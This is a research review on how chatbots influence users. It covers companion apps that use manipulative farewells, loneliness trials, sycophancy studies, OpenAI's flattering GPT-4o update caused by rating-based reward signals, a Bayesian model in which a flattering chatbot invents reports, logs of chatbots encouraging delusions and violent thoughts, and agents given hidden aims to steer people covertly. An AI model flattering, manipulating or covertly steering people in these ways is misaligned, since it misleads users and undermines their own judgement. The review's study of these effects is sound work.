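The average was 37 per cent, excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included complaining of neglect, exploiting the fear of missing out by hinting at a reward for staying, and role-playing physical restraint. The audit covers only how the apps respond to a goodbye, and many users close the app without saying one. In three sets of real conversations, between 12 and 23 per cent contained a farewell, although the share was higher in long conversations.

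To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the polite farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When Jessie answered "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When Jessie pleaded that it was being neglected, they stayed for 42 seconds.

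The reasons people stayed do not fit the attachment view well. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. The researchers detected no role for guilt or enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations where people wrote back. In three-quarters of them people repeated that they were leaving, and in over two-fifths they replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so it does not need a bond to work. Guilt may work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but none of the experiments tested that.

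In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving each reply. The pleading and restraining replies made them much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. People therefore have some defence against pleading and restraint, but the most effective tactic provoked little resistance. The immediate loss was under a minute and a half of someone's time, which matters mainly if it happens every day.

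### Weeks and months of use

In the largest early trial of everyday chatbot use, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to a text, neutral-voice or expressive-voice version, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

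Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month might have led some people both to talk more and to feel lonelier.

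The differences between randomly assigned groups are firmer evidence, but they are small and mixed. For the same amount of time spent, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages shrank with heavy use. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent. If intimate conversation were the main route to dependence, the people given personal topics should have ended more dependent.

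Longer studies have tried to separate cause from effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they later used chatbots more for company, and when they used chatbots more for company, they later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, only the first of these effects appeared. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

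*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those most involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and reported lower well-being. However, the researchers measured current chatbot use, human contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and turned to the app afterwards.

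*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem with a randomised trial. It blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, half for two weeks and half for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 SD relative to the one-day group and met more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered again. Mood and general well-being did not detectably change. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to feel better.

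This trial supports the worry about loneliness but not attachment as the explanation. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, and only 3 per cent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that while ChatGPT was blocked, they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked it. People can lose human contact by using a chatbot they feel no attachment to, because asking it is quicker than asking another person.

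### What memory adds

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot memory had no detectable effect on how much participants liked it or on their psychosocial health. Half of the participants used a version that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. Memory moved participants' view of the AI about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", while warmth moved it 14 points. Participants also found warm versions without memory more personalised than cold ones, so people can mistake a chatbot's friendly manner for familiarity with them.

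Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice supports the same conclusion. One group's chatbot knew nothing about them, another's remembered earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile from a long questionnaire. Closeness came mostly from repeated use, but the number of personal details in people's messages rose fastest in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people in the first two groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while people whose chatbot had a profile did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot using a profile seems more like a machine, and so less easily replaces a human adviser. No group went without AI, so a week of dwelling on difficult relationships might have caused the decline. Neither study lasted longer than a month, and a chatbot's memory could matter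 more once it covers years of someone's life.

### When companions relieve loneliness

De Freitas also led the best-known research on the benefits of companions, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). It found that one session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, a companion reduced loneliness over a week of daily use. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help, whereas a craving can make people overestimate the benefit.

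*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews further evidence of benefit, including a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion fared better than students without it. But a University of British Columbia trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), found no such benefit. For two weeks, 296 first-term students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting a student reduced loneliness, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the AI did no better than the journal.

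| Study | Duration | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | One conversation | Videos, or another person | Companion beat videos and matched a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily use | One week | Control group | Companion reduced it |
| UBC | Two weeks | Journal, or a fellow student | AI matched the journal and lost to the student |
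| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Fell without AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | No detectable difference in social health |
| Folk and Dunn | One year | None (survey) | Rose with use on one of two measures |

Duration explains part of the conflict. The most favourable results come from asking people how they feel shortly after a conversation, and relief that lasts an evening would hardly show up in a questionnaire weeks later. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood improved after conversations but their health was no better after a month. Duration can't explain everything, though, since one week of daily use helped in one experiment and two weeks had no effect in another.

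The comparison group probably matters more. An AI companion does well compared with an evening of watching videos and badly compared with a fellow student who might become a friend. The student trial may exaggerate the difference, because the paired students had met briefly in person and the AI may not have remembered earlier conversations. In ordinary life, the result depends on what the chatbot replaces. Someone who talks to it instead of ringing a brother loses company, but someone who talks to it at 3 a.m., when nobody else is awake, does not.

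Being lonely already could raise or lower a person's risk from chatbots. People with few friends have less human contact to lose, but they may also find a chatbot harder to stop using. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions, though low well-being may be why they sought it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the student trial and the year-long survey, compares chatbots to a snack that is worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace meals. Whether chatbots help severely lonely people remains unknown.

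### Does attachment make people easier to influence?

Feeling sad when a chatbot goes away is a vulnerability only if it also makes people easier to influence, and there is little evidence that it does. In the four-week trial, warm versions of the AI raised reliance by only 3 points out of 100. Reliance here means wanting to bring problems to the AI and habitually acting on what it said. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 9 points, but people who ask for personal advice have more advice to act on. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the AI, which would test the link directly, but left those results for a separate paper.

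Even a clear result would be hard to attribute to attachment alone, because the steering vector changed more than warmth. When Kirk and colleagues turned it up from λ = −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than in the trials, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 per cent. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant. People who grew attached to the warm versions may have been responding partly to the chatbot's frequent agreement.

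## The view that the wish for agreement is the main weakness

People like to hear that they are right, and they tend to think well of whoever tells them so. On this view, that preference is the vulnerability that most needs protection, because it can mislead people even when nobody is trying to persuade them. The chatbots in the political experiments argued for positions that researchers had assigned, whereas a sycophantic chatbot backs whatever the user already believes, so a mistaken user grows more confident in the mistake. Users rate the agreeable replies highly, companies train on those ratings, and the next model agrees more.

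### How often chatbots take the user's side

The Decoder describes a test case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park for having no bins.

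The case comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, who compared 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with human judgements. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to be an average of three gaps in percentage points:

- On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
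- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge quarrels, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The human rate was zero, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

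The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. For general advice, the typical model took a clear side in only about 900 of the 3,027 cases. The Reddit result is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a model answering at random would side with half the posters without any tendency to flatter. The harmful statements are better evidence because few of them leave much room for honest disagreement.

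### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would think they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the chatbot either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

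After discussing a real quarrel with the sycophantic chatbot, people rated themselves 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read agreement. People nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

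One of the experiments also varied the tone. A warm, human-sounding reply and a flat, machine-like one had about the same effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Agreement can therefore sway people without warmth, which is a problem for the view that attachment accounts for most of AI's influence. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

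The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking a side. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

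The sycophantic version did not make people detectably more certain of their views, or less humble about what they knew, than the neutral version did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. But in the three-week study, its users were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to the people closest to them.

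As with loneliness, the right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. Cheng and colleagues' results apply better to someone who would otherwise have asked a frank sister, while the smaller differences that Ibrahim and colleagues found apply better to someone who would have consulted a balanced source.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

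But more agreement does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, under four sets of instructions. One put accuracy first, one asked for mild sycophancy, one asked for strong sycophancy, and one left the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the model was right 82 per cent of the time under the accuracy-first instructions, 60 per cent under the ordinary ones and 9 per cent under the strongly sycophantic ones.

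In discussions with 200 people and writing tasks with 198 others, participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. The versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or how well they wrote, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed moderate differences. The ratings fit the idea that ordinary models already agree about as much as users like, so a company would gain little from more flattery but may lose approval by cutting it.

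On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

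OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

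The episode supports the claim that ratings can push a model towards agreement. It also suggests that people have some defence against flattery, because complaints and other signals exposed the problem within days. Milder agreement is harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

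*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a flattering chatbot can draw even a user who isn't gullible into a delusional spiral, in which a long conversation makes her increasingly sure of something false. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

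Suppose she wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous (H = 0) or safe (H = 1). It is in fact safe. News reports about it are either alarming or reassuring, and she knows that 60 per cent would be alarming if the vaccine were dangerous and 40 per cent if it were safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she voices worry 60 per cent of the time.
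2. The chatbot receives two new reports.
3. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, giving whichever report best supports the opinion she has just voiced and inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two reports at random and passes it on truthfully.
4. She updates her belief.

The update rule is:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(report | dangerous) / P(report | safe)

At first she does not know the chatbot can be sycophantic, so she treats every report as a fair sample. An alarming report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

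She begins undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. In the first round she happens to voice worry. Both new reports are reassuring, but the chatbot is in sycophantic mode and invents an alarming one. Her odds that the vaccine is dangerous rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. She is now more likely to voice worry than confidence. In the second round she voices worry again, receives another alarming report, and moves to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. Once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99 per cent sure that a safe vaccine is dangerous, though her only mistake was to trust the chatbot.

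Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0) this almost never happened. With an always sycophantic one (π = 1) it happened in half of the conversations. Even at π = 0.1 the rate was clearly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented reports at random, whatever the user said, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level, so the feedback between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies does harm beyond that of the false reports.

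### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

Stopping the chatbot from inventing anything would still leave it free to choose which true report to mention, as a canvasser can list only the favourable facts about road charges. When the user voices worry, a truthful sycophant mentions an alarming report unless both of that round's reports are reassuring. Because the vaccine is safe, each report has a 60 per cent chance of being reassuring, so both are reassuring 36 per cent of the time and she hears an alarming one the other 64 per cent. When she voices confidence, she hears an alarming report only if both are alarming, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

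The model's assumptions therefore give these chances that the next report she hears will be alarming, if the sycophantic chatbots are sycophantic in every round:

| Her belief that the vaccine is dangerous | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic but truthful | Sycophantic and free to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 69% | 40% | 49% | 69% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
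| 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

At first the truthful sycophant is no worse than the impartial chatbot, and its reports tend to lead her towards the truth. But if she happens to hear three alarming reports in a row, her belief in danger reaches 77 per cent, which is past the tipping point of about 71 per cent. From there, the next report is more likely to be alarming than reassuring. Truthfulness makes spirals rarer because she needs bad luck to reach the tipping point, but in the simulations the rate of spirals still rose with the level of sycophancy.

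Chandra and colleagues also tried telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She then has to estimate π as well as the vaccine's safety. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is sycophantic half the time and can make things up when it is. After she voices worry, the chance of an alarming report is 80 per cent if the vaccine is dangerous and 70 per cent if it is safe. Hearing one should raise her estimate that the vaccine is dangerous from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. A reassuring report would still count in full, because a sycophantic reply would not have been reassuring.

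This knowledge made spirals much rarer. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot, but they became less frequent from about 0.6, where the sycophancy was easy to detect. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the sycophant that told only truths misled the informed user more often than the one that invented claims, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias.

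The remaining risk for an informed user is small. If she reasons correctly and has an accurate picture of the chatbot's possible strategies, probability theory implies that she will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

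Real people may not discount agreement as well as the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found that labels lowered people's trust in a sycophantic chatbot without reliably changing how right they felt. However, real people can ask friends or consult other sources, which the simulated user cannot do. The model shows that spirals don't require bad reasoning, but it doesn't show how common they are.

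Experimental evidence supports part of the mechanism. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". After each guess, a chatbot supplied another example that fitted the true rule, and participants rated their confidence in the guess.

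With ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule in a number puzzle, and participants' confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 over three rounds. Results were similar when the researchers told the model to confirm each guess. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points. Participants did no worse with a version instructed to praise them enthusiastically than with the ordinary one, so the damage seems to come more from the choice of examples than from compliments. More people dropped out before the final rating in the random group than in any other, which may have distorted the confidence figures, and participants had little at stake in the puzzle.

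### The conversations of 19 users

Over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they had made a great scientific discovery or awakened a conscious machine. Journalists call this "AI psychosis". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised thinking. They obtained 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm. Some users answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

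The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's decisions agreed with those of most human coders 78 per cent of the time, though the human coders did not always agree with one another.

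More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages matched at least one of six codes for sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, for example by calling an idea worth billions of dollars. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of these cases and discouraged violence in a sixth.

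The 70 per cent figure covers more than excessive agreement. One of the six codes was for summarising what the user had said to show understanding, and it applied to 36 per cent of the chatbots' messages. Counsellors also summarise what a person has said, without necessarily endorsing it. Moore and colleagues had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual.

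In the same logs, all 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. It is therefore unclear from the logs whether agreement or attachment did more to keep people talking.

### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

The 19 users Moore and colleagues studied were recruited because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and logs that showed no sign of delusion were left out. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is unrepresentative, that the patterns are correlations, and that they lacked diagnoses for most of the users. Their study describes what happens in such conversations, but it can't show how many chatbot users are at risk.

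Counting cases does not establish causation either. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases. Suppose that one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, whatever technology they use. Among 500 million chatbot users, that would be 100,000 people a year. Many of them would have been talking to a chatbot as they became ill, so even a much larger number of reports could be coincidence.

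In a model by Chandra and colleagues, identical simulated users talk to the same chatbot, yet some end up certain of the truth and others certain of a falsehood, depending on chance events early in the conversation. This result weakens an argument a sceptic could make, that if most chatbots are sycophantic and very few users become deluded, the difference must lie in the users.

Psychiatrists disagree. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London, who examined 17 reported cases with colleagues, thinks chatbots can amplify delusions. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, he calls the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one". People have long had delusions about new technology, such as radios that listen to them, but chatbots, unlike radios, reply to what people say. Morrin also notes that the 17 people showed clear signs of delusion without the hallucinations or disordered thought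 typical of schizophrenia. This is some evidence against the idea that they were simply developing a familiar illness, though media reports are a poor basis for diagnosis.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes both sides of the dispute. Dohnány and colleagues, who include the psychiatrist Matthew Nour, propose that user and chatbot reinforce each other's false statements in a loop. The alternative, for which the paper cites the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, is that the chatbot has little or no influence and the delusion would have developed in much the same way without it. Both accounts predict chat logs in which users are delusional and chatbots agree with them, so researchers would have to estimate how much the user's and the chatbot's messages each change what the other says next.

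Individual histories rarely settle whether prior illness explains these cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant whom Chandra and colleagues describe, had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. His case is weaker evidence against prior illness than it first appears, because the phrase "increased his intake" implies that he was already taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality. The chatbot's advice may still have made things worse. Moore and colleagues also mention a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Those patients were not found through a support group, but most people in psychiatric care were already ill.

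Prior illness and sycophancy could both contribute to delusions. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who worked on the study of the 19 users, told Scientific American that AI can start a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. If nearly all the severe cases depend on such conditions, protection could focus on recognising those users and responding differently to them. If agreement can also lead healthy people into delusion, companies would have to make their chatbots less sycophantic for everyone, including the majority who prefer them as they are.

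## The view that people adopt a machine's judgement without noticing

People often consult a chatbot before they have an opinion for it to flatter. They take its suggestion, act on it, and may later remember the decision as their own. Some researchers consider this the most dangerous kind of influence because people can correct for it only once they notice it, a point Susser and colleagues made about hidden influence in general. A suggestion that comes as part of ordinary help doesn't put people on guard the way a sales pitch does. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (2023) applies the same argument to software that keeps adjusting the options on a screen to suit the user.

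### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's judgement even when it conflicts with one's own, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) calls it well documented. Deference is adopting a machine's judgement in place of one's own without checking it. It is broader than automation bias because it includes cases where the person had not formed a judgement of their own.

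Relying heavily on a machine is not in itself a bias. A pharmacist may use software to spot dangerous drug combinations and rarely check its work. If the software misses fewer than she would, her patients are safer. Her trust is reasonable as long as it depends on how reliable the software is for the case in front of her. It would be automation bias if she handed over ten times the usual dose because the software had approved it.

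People can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode the confident ones.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Companies increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 data analysts, who spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

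The analysts had data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each with two defensible options:

- They could measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs.
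- They could compare how farms changed after joining the service, or compare members' farms directly and adjust for other differences.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had joined or on the whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers.

A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. A hidden system prompt told the agent to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

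The participants knew the statistical methods well. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, all of them had passed a test on working out causes from data, and 65 per cent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. However, they were new to farming, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less.

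The experiment mainly compared analysts whose agents favoured opposite options. Suppose 70 per cent of analysts would measure the harvest per hectare if left alone. If they ignored the agent, 70 per cent would still do so whichever way the coin fell, and analysts' choices would match the agent's about half the time. In the experiment, they matched 86 per cent of the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Even those who had already taken a side switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent favoured the other option.

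The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points), which could be due to chance. But the agent had already influenced the estimate that the recommendation was based on. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues call exploratory, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of recommendations on whether to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

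### What the analysts failed to notice

When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Wright, six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance.

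The 15 per cent figure is a poor measure of awareness, though it has attracted the most attention. A doctor justifying a prescription explains what the drug does, and doesn't usually name the colleague who suggested it. The analysts may likewise have left out the agent because nobody had asked where their reasons came from. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and nearly half did not rate the recommendation as more their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they simply went along with it.

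Many of the analysts probably knew, then, that they were following the agent's advice. But they had no way of knowing that a coin toss had decided which option the agent recommended, and that it would have argued just as well for the other. Because the agent supplies a justification along with the choice, being able to justify a choice doesn't show that a person made it independently.

The order in which the agent and the analyst gave their views seems to have mattered. KIberblick reports that in 77 per cent of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. The order could also explain why the radiologists behaved so differently. A radiologist can form an opinion from a scan without the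 software, whereas many of the analysts probably had no opinion until the agent gave them one.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that neither research experience nor education nor distrust of AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. The study had only 50 participants, most of whom usually followed the agent, so it could have missed moderate differences. People who knew farming might also have had firmer views about which measure to use.

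### Hidden aims, with and without a list of tactics

Following the agent was not clearly a mistake for the analysts, because both options in each choice were defensible. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could steer people towards options that were worse for them. The 233 participants read requests from imaginary users and rated four possible answers, one good and three harmful. They then discussed the answers with an agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

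Half the participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, where the harmful options included an apparent scam and a cheap device with a costly subscription. The other half considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, where the harmful options included avoiding the problem and blaming themselves.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A second agent had a hidden aim. It scored 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

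| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper also gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent on purchases, but its calculated effect sizes match 28.3.)

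The list of tactics did not make people more likely to switch to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, but their experiment doesn't quite show that, because the second agent also had instructions to consider the participant's personality and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy. The result suggests only that a ready-made list made little difference to GPT-4o, perhaps because it could already produce such tactics without one.

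About 11 people became suspicious about purchases when the agent had the list, compared with about 5 when it did not, a difference that could be chance. The group with more suspicion did not make fewer harmful choices. These figures probably understate how many people noticed something, because the researchers counted only suspicions that participants volunteered in open comments.

The scenarios were hypothetical. Nobody spent their own money or had a real quarrel to mend, and the products were invented, so participants could not look up reviews. They may have given in more easily than they would in real life. But the study excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, who might have been easier to influence.

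### Arguing with the machine

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who checked an AI's analyses by challenging them. The AI responded by arguing harder, adding claims of credibility, further reasoning and emotional appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and advise companies to check AI output outside the conversation that produced it.

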